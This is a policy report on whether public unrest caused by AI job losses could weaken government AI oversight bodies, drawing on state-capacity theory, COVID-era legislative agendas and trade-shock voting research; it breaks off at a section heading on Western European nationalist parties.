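# Whether Unrest over AI Would Weaken Governments' Ability to Oversee It

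## The claim that unrest would weaken AI oversight

AI oversight consists of the public bodies and laws that test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), set duties for its developers, and enforce those duties. Most of it is new. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs a testing center called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally the US AI Safety Institute. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work. These bodies need a functioning government to do their job, and several writers on AI expect the technology to put governments under severe strain during the years when the models become most powerful.

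The worry is that AI will take jobs and upset institutions that developed when change was slower, and that people will revolt in the streets or at the ballot box. The state, busy with the revolt or controlled by those who won it, would then lose some of its ability to carry out its decisions, and frontier AI would go unsupervised as it grew more capable. Unrest here means protest, threats, violence and electoral revolt on a scale that disrupts ordinary government. This includes a landslide for an anti-establishment party but not a routine change of government.

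The last step depends heavily on timing. If a testing body has two bad years and then recovers, little is lost unless the models advanced a great deal in between. It also depends on how much oversight there was to lose. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one AI race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and finds neither meaningfully regulated. If he is right, unrest could do most of its harm by stopping oversight from growing. That harm would not appear as a budget cut. It would have to be measured against the oversight a calmer country would have built, which is much harder to observe.

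### State capacity and its five parts

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, an idea that owes much to the sociologist Michael Mann. His paper *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of power that people conflate when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann illustrates the difference with a Red Queen who can have anyone nearby beheaded on command, but whose subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. Modern democracies have little despotic power but a lot of infrastructural power. They can tax income at source, which no state managed before about 1850, and enforce a decision almost anywhere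 in the country within the day.

Despotic and infrastructural power can move in opposite directions. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably traded some infrastructural power for despotic power, and he noted that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. With AI, a president might order a model off the market in an afternoon, but knowing which model to order off, and whether the company has complied, takes infrastructural power. Infrastructural power requires more than information. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a case from tax collection in which a machine-learning tool correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

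Mann was writing about whole states. For a body that tests AI models, capacity depends on attention, staff, money, independence and legitimacy.

Attention here means the time that legislators, ministers and senior officials give to AI. A testing body needs their attention once to get a legal basis, and again whenever it finds something alarming, because testers generally report their findings to others who decide what to do. When a crisis diverts attention or money from one policy area to another, the loss is usually called crowding out.

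Governments need staff who can build an evaluation (say, of whether a model can break into a computer network without help) and can tell a real result from a flaw in the test. Such people are in short supply even before any unrest, and AI companies hire from the same small pool. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) reports that private-sector job listings in the United States are four times as likely to be AI-related as public-sector ones. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists workforce constraints among the obstacles to AI use in federal agencies.

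An oversight body needs money for salaries, secure facilities and computing time for tests. Steady funding also matters, because a body funded one year at a time cannot promise anyone a career.

Agency independence is the freedom to hire, judge and publish without direction from elected politicians. For an agency that tests AI models, the hard case is when a model that fails belongs to a company the government likes or needs.

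Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even when people dislike the decision. If an AI testing body has little legitimacy, much of the public may ignore its results even when they are sound, and companies will find it easier to resist the body.

Damage to one part of a government's oversight capacity tends to spread, since good staff leave when politicians rewrite their findings. But one part can also improve while another gets worse. Public anger might bring an AI agency more attention and a larger budget and, in the same year, a director chosen mainly for loyalty. There would then be no single answer to whether the agency's capacity had risen or fallen.

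### An invented example and some arithmetic

Unrest could weaken a government's oversight of AI even if nobody decides to end that oversight. In a hypothetical country, an AI testing office has sixty staff. Within two years, AI systems take over most of the bookkeeping and call-center work in two of the country's poorer regions. Strikes and road blockades follow, and a new party wins the next election by promising to punish the experts who let it happen. The legislature spends its next session on income support and never votes on a bill that would have let the office demand access to models. The new government freezes hiring, so nobody replaces the fifteen testers who leave for industry. The minister asks to see reports before publication. By custom, companies hand over their models four weeks before release, which used to be long enough, but testing now takes ten weeks. When a model arrives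 that can plan and run a cyberattack by itself, the office's warning comes out six weeks after the product.

The strikes in this story could plausibly frighten the legislature into passing the access bill in a month and doubling the office's budget instead. So the example shows only that its sequence of events is coherent.

All four steps have to happen, so the probability of the whole sequence is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each probability is 0.7, the product is about 0.24, so the sequence is unlikely even though every step is likely. At 0.9 per step the product is 0.66, and at 0.5 it is 0.06. A revolt may be improbable in general but quite probable after mass job losses, and the Calculation should use the second probability.

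The third step, however, requires serious damage to only one of the five parts. Suppose each part has a 0.3 chance of such damage and the five chances are independent. The probability that at least one part suffers it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. In practice the chances are linked, because an agency can lose both its director and its budget after the same election. In the extreme case where all five parts fail together or not at all, the probability is 0.3. Replacing the third 0.7 with 0.83 gives a probability of about 0.29 for the whole sequence, and replacing it with 0.3 gives about 0.10.

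But the third step requires only that at least one part be damaged, and the weaker that condition is, the less likely it is to lead to the fourth step. An office that has lost its reputation but kept its engineers may continue to test effectively. All of these numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

### What Hammond, McGuire and Barak expect

The fullest account of governments overtaken by AI is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. The essays focus mainly on AI's indirect effects on institutions rather than on what AI systems might do directly. Hammond argues that technology changes faster than the institutions around it can adapt. In his account, private organizations adopt AI quickly while constitutional limits and slow procedure hold the government back, and he expects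 "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society".

Hammond's third essay turns this into a timeline for a US government that changes little or not at all. Around 2030 Congress panics. AI lobbyists and automated callers flood members' offices, and hasty proposals fail. In the early 2030s regulatory agencies "simply lack the capacity to track it all", and some collapse under the volume of material they receive. Tax revenue falls as income moves from labor to capital, and the tax authority audits a far smaller share of returns. Courts push disputes into private arbitration. The government requires safety evaluations of the strongest models for a while, but this system breaks down around 2040 because the necessary computing power has become commonplace. Private infrastructure providers are left to decide who may deploy what. At the end of the story, engineers are about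 to switch on a possibly dangerous superintelligent system, and nobody is in a position to stop them.

Hammond's account is limited evidence for the claim because it is a scenario, which he himself calls informed speculation, and because rioters have almost no part in it. His agencies fail because they cannot handle the volume of demands on them and because private services take over their functions. He returned to this theme in a 2026 podcast interview with Forethought, a research organization, where he discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators, a computer security term for flooding a server with requests until it stops responding. Populist leaders, who set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, appear in the essays as a symptom of institutions that no longer fit their society, whereas the claim about unrest requires them to be a cause.

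Bullock and two coauthors, including Hammond, describe the same concern using an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who place free societies in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to govern and a state too strong to resist. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could erode the state's legitimacy as private actors with powerful AI outperform it, or give the state surveillance tools that no earlier government had. Anyone who forecasts weaker government therefore has to explain why the second effect would not dominate.

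Public anger plays a larger part in the forecast of Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites polling in which 26 percent of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 percent negative ones, and he counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025. As job losses and misuse become personal, he argues, voters will exert more pressure than a policy of near-zero federal regulation can withstand. He fears that the longer Congress waits, the likelier it becomes that the response will be "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis", which might fail to protect Americans and damage the country's competitiveness. McGuire warns of bad law but does not say that the government would lose the ability to enforce it, and in his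 account attention, the first of the five parts, rises sharply.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, comes closest to linking unrest to a failure of oversight. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of several failures at once. In his scenario, the public blames AI for large job losses and turns against it. Data center construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve what they have for their richest clients. Then a terrorist group uses AI in a moderate-sized attack. The US government panics and bars all new models from general release, and the strongest systems then run only inside the companies and in national security work. China begins its own secret program, and eventually one side is tempted to strike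 first.

The government in this sketch has plenty of what Mann calls despotic power, since it can keep a whole industry's products from the public by decree, but outside scrutiny is lost. Barak adds that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive and so may fail to check it. He wants oversight bodies to have strong AI models of their own. Yet he is fairly confident that a democratic government will have to act if AI hurts most voters economically, though it will act better if it has thought about the problem beforehand.

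None of the three defends the whole sequence. Hammond describes a state that loses capacity with hardly any revolt, while McGuire and Barak describe a revolt after which the state acts rashly. They argue least for the link from revolt to lost capacity, on which the claim rests. Vaintrob gives another reason for caution about that link. She warns that the federal government is falling so far behind the private sector in its use of AI that it might be unable to respond to grave AI-driven dangers. She attributes this to scarce technical talent, awkward procurement and old computer systems. Those problems could badly weaken an agency even in a country without unrest, so it would be a mistake to blame unrest for that decline.

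### Two rival views

Turmoil has also led governments to build new institutions. Bullock and colleagues recount that industrialization brought crowded cities, inequality and social unrest, that people demanded government intervention, and that the welfare state followed, along with the modern bureaucracies that ran it. Social insurance and collective bargaining also somewhat weakened the populist socialist movements of the time. Hammond points to the centuries after the printing press, when Europe's warring kingdoms built armies and professional tax collection to survive one another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give a smaller and quicker example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and the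 crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. The crash was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to one problem.

These precedents differ greatly in speed. The welfare state of the early twentieth century came several generations after the first factories, and an AI regulator that took as long would come late. The circuit breakers came quickly, but American stock markets already had a regulator with staff and legal powers, and the fault was narrow enough for a rule to fix. The rival view looks strongest where a shock makes the problem clear and a competent body already exists to deal with it. Mass unemployment would draw attention to benefits and taxes, but not obviously to testing models for dangerous capabilities, so a government could grow enormously in response without adding to its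 few AI testers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument disputes the first step in this sequence. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build on them, and both from adoption, in which people and firms change how they work. Each stage takes time. Electric generators were in wide use for nearly forty years before productivity figures showed much benefit, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. In medicine and other fields where errors are costly, safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that economic effects will take decades and that a sudden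 shock is implausible. Institutions would then have time to adjust, as they did to electricity.

The usage figures are more than two years old, and several generations of models have appeared since. McGuire cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. These findings do not refute the argument, which grants that methods may improve quickly but denies that the economy must keep pace. A better reply is that unrest does not require an economy-wide shock. Narayanan and Kapoor list massive job losses in specific occupations and democratic backsliding among the likely harms of "normal" AI, and they note that the Industrial Revolution, though gradual, produced harsh conditions and the rise of socialism. People can also become angry about AI before it is widely adopted. McGuire's polling shows widespread dislike of AI, though he admits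 that the subject did not appear at the time in Gallup's tracking poll of the country's most important problems.

A deeper disagreement is about whether slow adoption would help overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deployment, so slow adoption would make AI safer as well as give governments more time. In Barak's scenario, the most dangerous systems operate inside the companies that made them, so slower adoption by the wider economy would not reduce the danger. If he is right, slow diffusion would spare the state some unrest but give overseers no more time to catch up with the most advanced systems. The two sides hardly differ on staffing, since Narayanan and Kapoor include more technical expertise in government among the measures that help whichever view of AI proves correct.

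### Nine cases and what each one tests

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, criticize sweeping visions of how AI will remake institutions as "more liable to confuse smart people and lead them astray" than to guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that estimates of AI risk aren't based on any class of comparable past events. That objection is fair for the end of the sequence, but there is more evidence about the middle. Governments have lived through pandemics, financial crashes, factory closures and populist election victories, and researchers can trace what happened to particular agencies and legislatures afterwards.

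This report therefore examines nine cases, each with an identifiable shock or conflict and a public function whose condition can be traced through it. Five come from earlier crises that did not concern AI but whose consequences have had years to appear. The other four come from AI policy, so they are closer to the question but have a short record. The cases include episodes in which turmoil may have strengthened oversight, because a collection of only failures would support the claim even if it were false. Nine selected cases cannot establish how often unrest damages a state, but they can show whether a given kind of damage occurs at all, how long it lasts, and what protected the institutions that escaped it.

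| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Legislative agendas during the COVID-19 pandemic | Attention: whether an emergency crowds out other lawmaking, and for how long |
| Trade and robot shocks and the vote for populist parties | The step before capacity: whether job losses lead to electoral revolt |
| Expert agencies under populist governments | Independence and staff |
| American public health agencies after COVID-19 | Legitimacy, and what follows for staff when it falls |
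| Regulators' budgets after the 2008 financial crisis | Money |
| Conflict over data centers in American towns, 2025–2026 | Legitimacy and attention, at the level of local government |
| The American federal AI testing center, 2023–2026 | Staff, money and independence in an AI oversight body |
| Dependence on AI for crisis response | Independence and staff, when a government relies on the systems it is supposed to restrain |
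| AI laws passed in times of turmoil | Attention, from the rival side: whether turmoil produces oversight |

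## Legislative agendas during the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 is a good test of whether an emergency takes lawmakers' attention away from other business, because it reached nearly every legislature within weeks and had nothing to do with most pending bills. But some of its effects would not carry over to a wave of strikes or a populist landslide, because it was a disease rather than a revolt and it closed the buildings where legislators work.

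### Why attention is scarce

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policymaking on the fact that leaders can deal with only a few things at once. A government can handle hundreds of issues at the same time because ministries, committees and agencies work in parallel, but issues that need cabinet agreement or a vote of the full chamber have to wait their turn. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) explain in *Policymaking in times of crisis* that leaders ignore most issues most of the time and leave them to officials who follow standard procedures. Those officials may lack the authority to make an important decision when one is needed.

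Policy in any one field barely changes for years, then changes a great deal when the field reaches the top of the agenda. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. *Evaluating punctuated equilibrium dynamics within a crisis context* (2023) tracked COVID-19 measures week by week in 166 countries and found that even pandemic policy changed in short bursts, with no broad difference between democracies and autocracies.

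Under this theory, an AI testing office could withstand a good deal of neglect, because its staff can keep evaluating models while ministers focus on other issues. It would still need a legislative vote to establish its legal basis.

### What happened in Germany

The most direct evidence on crowding out comes from Knill and Steinebach's *What has happened and what has not happened due to the coronavirus* (2022). They studied the proposals that came before the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament. They chose Germany because its strong civil service and well-developed committees help legislators work on many subjects at once, so crowding out should be hard to find there. If the pandemic displaced other business in Germany, it probably did so in other rich democracies too.

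Knill and Steinebach added 1,626 legislative proposals, from 2014 to the end of February 2021, to an existing dataset covering 1975 to 2013. They sorted the proposals into 20 policy areas and calculated each area's agenda share, which is the number of proposals on it in a year divided by all proposals in that year. They compared each area's share in 2020 and early 2021 with its average for 2016 to 2019 and expressed the difference as a percentage of that average. An area that went from 3 to 6 percent of the agenda would count as gaining 100 percent.

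Domestic commerce gained 252 percent, agriculture 41, education 38, government operations 32 and social welfare 24. Immigration fell the most, by 70 percent, followed by international affairs (29), civil rights (27), technology (26) and the environment (24). Health did not gain, even in a health emergency, because the executive made most health policy by order once the Bundestag had declared the emergency. Those measures therefore never came before parliament as proposals.

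To find out whether the pandemic had caused these shifts, Knill and Steinebach read all 375 proposals from the crisis period. The sponsors of 85 of them, or 23 percent, cited the pandemic as a reason. One such proposal was to cut value added tax from 19 to 16 percent to stimulate growth. Each additional pandemic-related proposal in a policy area was associated with a gain of about seven percentage points in that area's share of the agenda. Part of that relationship is automatic, because each pandemic proposal counts toward its area's share. Still, the gains went to fields whose advocates could plausibly present their plans as a response to the crisis.

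The losses were less dramatic than the percentages make them look. Agenda shares always vary, and only five of the 20 areas changed by more than is normal for a year compared with the previous four. Technology, the area closest to AI, was one of five areas that had received at least 1.5 times their long-run share between 2016 and 2019. After falling 26 percent, it would still have had at least about 1.1 times its usual share.

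### An invented legislature with 200 slots

A hypothetical legislature can take up 200 bills a year and does so in order of urgency. A bill that would give an AI testing office access to unreleased models ranks 160th, so the legislature would reach it in an ordinary year. Then mass layoffs set off a wave of strikes, and bills about the crisis take 60 of the 200 slots. That leaves 140 for everything else, so the legislature doesn't reach the access bill that year.

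If its sponsors instead add a clause requiring AI companies to report which jobs their models are replacing, the bill can compete for the 60 crisis slots. It may well pass, but the office would then have a new duty and possibly no staff to carry it out.

When the strikes end, the legislature again has 200 slots. It would need 260 to handle the 60 displaced bills as well as a normal year's business. If its sponsors reintroduce the access bill, it has to compete with whatever has become urgent in the meantime.

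If a crisis takes up 30 percent of the agenda and displaces other business evenly, every unrelated field loses 30 percent of its share. The German figures roughly fit this pattern. Pandemic-related proposals made up 23 percent of the agenda, while technology lost 26 percent of its share and the environment lost 24 percent.

The example's weak point is that it assumes a fixed number of slots. Knill and Steinebach suspect that there is a limit to what the Bundestag can process, but their own totals work out at roughly 17 proposals a month from 2014 to 2019 and 27 a month during the crisis period. Parliaments are often busier late in a term, which may account for some of the increase. With that increase, an area could lose a quarter of its share and still see slightly more proposals than before. Of the five areas whose share fell most, only immigration would clearly have had fewer. A lower share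 of the agenda therefore does not have to mean less legislation, although legislators may still have spent less time on each proposal, which a count does not measure.

### Which subjects can share in a crisis

Whether unrest over AI would crowd out AI oversight depends partly on whether anyone can connect the two. Knill and Steinebach describe advocates in every field competing to present their cause as part of the emergency. The facts of the crisis limit which causes they can plausibly present this way. It was easy to connect unemployment benefits with COVID-19 and much harder to connect equal rights for same-sex couples with it.

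*Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) examined whether economic crises affect policy change more in fields remote from the economy. It covered social, environmental and morality policy (such as abortion, euthanasia and prostitution) in 13 Western European countries from 1980 onward. For each field, the researchers calculated how much a country's stock of policies changed from year to year, in economic crises and in better times. During crises, the variance of these changes fell by 58 percent in social policy, 67 percent in environmental policy and 83 percent in morality policy. Large changes became rarer in all three fields, especially in morality policy, which has the least to do with the economy. In social and environmental policy, though, the few large changes that did occur tended to be more extreme than usual. The researchers call this puzzling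 and suggest that a remote issue can still reach the top of the agenda if someone frames it as relevant to the crisis.

AI policy would be much more closely related to unrest over AI than climate or immigration policy was to COVID-19, though some AI bills would be more closely related than others. A bill on severance pay for displaced workers would obviously be a response to the unrest, but sponsors of a bill on testing models for the ability to design pathogens would have to work to frame it as one, and they might have to accept additions like the one in the invented example.

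### Whether neglected subjects catch up

Neglecting a policy area for a year would matter little if legislators caught up afterwards. The pandemic was still going on when Knill and Steinebach wrote, so they studied four earlier economic crises in Germany, those of 1982, 1994, the early 2000s (the end of the dot-com boom) and 2008–2009. For each of 20 policy areas, they compared the change in its share of the agenda during the crisis with its share over the following four years, relative to its long-run average. If legislators had caught up, the areas that lost the most share would have had the largest shares afterwards, relative to their averages. They found no such relationship across the 80 combinations of area and crisis. Housing and education lost share in all four crises.

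Three areas did come back strongly, each with more than twice its average share after the crisis.

- Environmental policy had all but vanished from the agenda around 1982. Then Germans noticed that their forests were dying, and the government adopted a range of measures against industrial air pollution.
- Foreign trade recovered after 1994 because Germany had to conclude new agreements with post-Soviet states and adjust its laws to the European single market.
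- Energy recovered after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which opened the way for Germany's turn away from nuclear power.

In all three cases something new happened in the field itself. Nobody went back to the neglected bills simply because there was time again.

The lack of a relationship means that policy areas which had lost share did no better or worse afterwards than those which had gained. They lost some years of attention during the crisis but did not go into lasting decline, although a supplementary test faintly suggested that they kept losing share after the next election. A two-year delay could be much more serious in AI policy than in housing policy, because capabilities that double every four months, the pace McGuire cites, would double six times in that period.

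An AI accident could put AI oversight back on legislative agendas, as Fukushima did for energy policy. That would be a poor way to make up for lost time, because testing models before release is meant to prevent such accidents.

### The US Congress in 2020

For a few months in 2020, the pandemic displaced nearly all other business in Congress. Members mostly worked from home between March and June. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that Congress held three series of votes in that period, all on COVID-19 legislation, and postponed its other legislative business until late in the year. By the end of the third quarter it had enacted eleven pandemic laws, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. Those laws paid for loans, benefits, testing and care, but none changed institutions to prevent the next pandemic. Congress put relief first and left reform for later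 even on the subject that had everyone's attention, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI crisis would produce careful oversight while it lasts.

Only 28 of the bills introduced in 2020 had become law by mid-December, according to Axios' *Productivity in Congress tanked in 2020* (2020). The figure came from the software firm Quorum and was the lowest for any year since its records began in 1990. Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck* counted 344 laws from the full two-year Congress and found that 151 of them, or 44 percent, had passed in its last two months, a higher proportion than in any Congress since at least 1973–1974. One act of nearly 5,600 pages combined a COVID-19 relief package with the annual budget and with bills on energy, aircraft safety and student aid. Some neglected legislation therefore passed before the end of the year because it was included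 in a package that Congress had to pass.

Even after the rush, this Congress was one of the least productive in five decades. The pandemic was only one reason. Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate, and three of the four Congresses that passed fewer laws had sat in the previous ten years, before the pandemic began.

Congress also supervises the executive branch by holding hearings and sending letters that demand information. Reynolds and Gode (2021), in *Divided Government, Disruptive President*, recorded every hearing and public letter from House committees in 2019 and 2020 and identified those that scrutinized the executive.

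| Oversight of the executive by House committees | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 261 | 144 |
| Hearings on the COVID-19 response | none | 51 |
| Hearings on technology and transportation | 22 | 7 |
| Hearings on energy and environment | 35 | 15 |
| Letters | 541 | 780 |
| Letters on the COVID-19 response | none | 339 |
| Letters on technology and transportation | 26 | 22 |
| Letters on energy and environment | 62 | 47 |

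Hearings fell sharply while letters rose by 44 percent, so either count alone gives a misleading picture of oversight. The change is clearer when the pandemic is left out. Hearings on all other subjects fell from 261 to 93, a drop of nearly two thirds. Letters on other subjects fell from 541 to 441, but most of that decline disappears if one also excludes 81 letters that the Judiciary Committee sent in March 2019 for a single investigation.

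Reynolds and Gode attribute the fall in hearings largely to the way the pandemic changed the House's operations. Committees could not easily meet to hold hearings. Letters, which did not require a meeting, did not fall nearly as much. If the pandemic had reduced hearings only by diverting members' attention, letters on unrelated subjects should have fallen about as steeply. Unrest that left the Capitol open would therefore probably reduce hearings less than COVID-19 did.

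### Climate policy as a test

Climate policy is a useful check because people predicted at the time that the pandemic would stall it. In April 2020, *How the pandemic upended climate politics* (Sobczyk, 2020) quoted an official at an environmental group who said, "We obviously can only deal with one crisis at a time". He and others remembered the last recession. A bill to cap and price greenhouse gas emissions had stalled in the Senate after 2009, and a former White House climate adviser blamed the weak economy. But the 2009 economic stimulus was widely considered the country's biggest clean energy bill up to that point. The recession hurt proposals that would have raised costs for industry and helped those that spent money.

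In 2020, Republicans kept changes to renewable energy tax credits out of the $2 trillion relief package. By May, the pandemic had derailed House Democrats' climate plans, and their leaders were trying to attach provisions to bills that had to pass, according to *Democrats look to rescue climate agenda amid pandemic* (Sobczyk, 2020). The energy measures in December's giant act show that provisions could pass this way. EESI's *A Breakdown of 2020 Climate and Environment Congressional Hearings* counted 79 hearings on climate and the environment, down from 134 in 2019. The whole decline was in the House, where hearings fell from 110 to 51, while the Senate's rose from 24 to 28.

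The European Union, by contrast, adopted its Climate Law in 2021, making climate neutrality by 2050 a legal obligation. The European Commission had proposed the law in early March 2020, just before most of Europe locked down. A crisis therefore need not stop a major law on another subject. But one law does not refute the German findings, which concern averages across many proposals, and the environment's share of the Bundestag's agenda fell during the same period. Timing may have helped the Climate Law, since it was already on the agenda when the emergency began. If so, an AI bill already in committee when unrest breaks out has better prospects than one not yet introduced.

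The American experience also suggests that safety testing could be hard to require in a slump, because it costs companies money and so resembles carbon pricing more than clean energy subsidies. If AI companies were among the few still investing, legislators might hesitate to burden them, but voters who blamed those companies for the slump might want them burdened.

### From legislatures to executives

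Emergencies also change who makes decisions. By March 24, 2020, 29 U.S. state and territorial legislatures had postponed or interrupted their sessions, and 12 more had adjourned without setting a date to return, according to the Iowa Legislature's *NCSL COVID-19 Webinar* (2020). Two months later, *Maintaining Legislative Continuity Through Emergencies* (Bassetti and Weiner, 2020) found that 57 percent of the country's population lived in states whose legislatures were not meeting. Some of those legislatures would have finished by then anyway, but 13 had suspended or postponed their sessions because of the pandemic.

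While legislatures were absent, governors acted by executive order, most of them within days of one another. Birkhead, Harden and Windett (2023), in *Executive-Legislative Policymaking Under Crisis*, combined 15 policy choices, such as mask mandates and business closures, into a single measure of how strict each governor was. Democratic governors were stricter than Republican ones, but governors of both parties were less strict where the legislature was more conservative, even after the researchers controlled for the governor's party and the state's health risks. Governors seem to have anticipated what legislators would later tolerate, so legislatures had some influence even while absent.

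Between 2020 and 2022, legislators in every state except Iowa introduced at least one bill to change pandemic policy, increase supervision of the executive or limit the governor's emergency powers. Party control mattered most in how legislatures responded, although Birkhead and colleagues had expected them to correct governors whose policies were too strict or too lenient. A Democratic governor whose orders were of average strictness was 40 to 80 percentage points more likely to face a successful response from a Republican legislature than from a Democratic one.

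Germany's parliament gave up less power during the pandemic than its critics feared. *The German Bundestag in the Corona Crisis* examined parliamentary documents from the first wave and found that the Bundestag had substantial influence on pandemic policy, though its members explained this poorly to voters.

A shift toward the executive has mixed effects on AI oversight. A president could restrict a dangerous model by order long before Congress scheduled a hearing, if existing law allowed it. But the next president could withdraw the order just as quickly, so companies would have little reason to plan their releases around it. If the pattern in the states held, Congress's eventual response would also depend more on the president's party than on whether the order had worked.

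### Work that agenda counts leave out

Agenda share measures only new proposals, but much of a government's work is carrying out laws already passed. Knill and Steinebach acknowledge this when they write that neglected fields often suffer "silently". The public may notice nothing for years if budgets and the capacity to implement existing law hold steady. They also concede that neglect can occasionally help, because politicians compromise more easily on a subject that is no longer useful in campaigns. AI testing might benefit in this way if unrest made every other question about AI bitterly partisan.

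A count of hearings can also leave out useful committee work. The House's special committee on climate held 15 hearings in 2019 and only three in 2020, but according to EESI, it was preparing a comprehensive staff report, which it released in June 2020.

Routine work does not always continue undisturbed, however. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont summarize a study by Bevan and Greene of British secondary legislation, the detailed rules that government departments issue under existing acts, from 1987 to 2022. The number of these rules fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the change of government in 2015 and the Brexit crisis that followed. Brexit resembles unrest over AI more closely than a pandemic does, because it began with a vote against the advice of most of the political establishment and then occupied the civil service for years.

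An AI testing office could face the same problem. Its engineers could probably continue their evaluations, but the lawyers and officials in its parent department might have to switch to working on unemployment benefits. The office could then keep finding dangerous capabilities while nobody turned its findings into rules.

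## Trade and robot shocks and the vote for populist parties

AI can weaken governments through unrest only if people who lose work to it revolt, most likely through their votes. It is too early to test this on AI, but since the 1990s rich countries have been through two similar shocks: a surge of manufactured imports from China and the spread of industrial robots. Both brought gains overall, but particular people in particular places lost their jobs. Researchers have compared how the hard-hit places voted with how less affected places did.

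### How researchers measure exposure

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. This affected textile towns far more than towns where most people worked in hospitals and colleges. Researchers calculate the expected effect on each town from the industries it already had, rather than from the number of jobs it lost, because jobs also disappear when a local employer is badly run.

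Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the national shock to that industry and added up the results:

Eᵣ = Σₖ (Lᵣₖ / Lᵣ) × Sₖ

Eᵣ is the exposure of region r, Lᵣₖ is the number of people in the region working in industry k, Lᵣ is the region's total employment, and Sₖ is the national shock to industry k. For trade, Sₖ is the growth in imports of the industry's goods from China, divided by the size of the domestic market for those goods in a base year. For robots, Sₖ is the number of robots the industry added per worker.

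Two invented regions show how the formula works.

| | Jobs in region A | Jobs in region B | Rise in Chinese imports, as a share of the national market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 4.5% | 1% | 15 points |
| Food processing | 10.5% | 14% | 1 point |
| Everything else | 85% | 85% | 0 |

Region A's exposure is 0.045 × 15 + 0.105 × 1 = 0.78 points, and region B's is 0.01 × 15 + 0.14 × 1 = 0.29 points. Both regions have 15 percent of their jobs in factories, so the whole difference comes from what the factories make. Autor and colleagues found the same gap, 0.49 points, between American congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

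Furniture imports might have surged because Americans were building more houses, in which case American furniture makers would have been hiring too. To address this, the researchers use an instrument, a second measure that moves with exposure but should have no other connection to local politics. They recalculate each region's exposure using the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and local job shares from ten years earlier. They then use only the part of American exposure that this second measure predicts. When Chinese factories become much more productive, furniture imports rise in both the United States and Japan, whereas a housing boom in Ohio does not raise imports in Japan. A boom that all rich countries shared would still distort the results.

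These studies compare regions with one another, so they would not detect a rise in a populist party's vote that imports or robots caused equally in every region. We therefore cannot tell from the results below how much of a populist party's national rise came from either shock.

### Seats and votes in the United States

The China shock changed who won seats in Congress more than it changed each party's share of the vote. Between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district with region A's exposure than in one with region B's, but the Republican share of the vote hardly moved and may have fallen slightly. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the winner, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were already safe for one party. Turnout rose by 2.6 percentage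 points more in the more exposed district.

Moderates lost the most. By 2016, the more exposed district was about 13 percentage points more likely to have elected a conservative Republican, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. In counties without a non-Hispanic white majority, liberal Democrats gained 21.5 points, largely from moderates in their own party. Several of these estimates are only marginally significant, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". For AI oversight, the loss of moderates may matter more than which party gained, since a law giving testers access to unreleased models would probably need votes from both parties.

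In presidential elections, where every county chooses between the same candidates, the more exposed counties moved about one point further toward the Republican between 2000 and 2008, and the shift was still there in 2016. A shift that small can still decide the result in a close state.

Districts exposed to Chinese imports were no more likely than others to elect Republicans to Congress until 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization. By then a financial crisis had hit, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was backing candidates. Perhaps voters in these districts needed a second shock, or somebody new to vote for. If anger over AI took as long to affect congressional elections, most of the damage to oversight would come years after the first layoffs, when the models would be far more capable.

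### Nationalist parties in Western Europe

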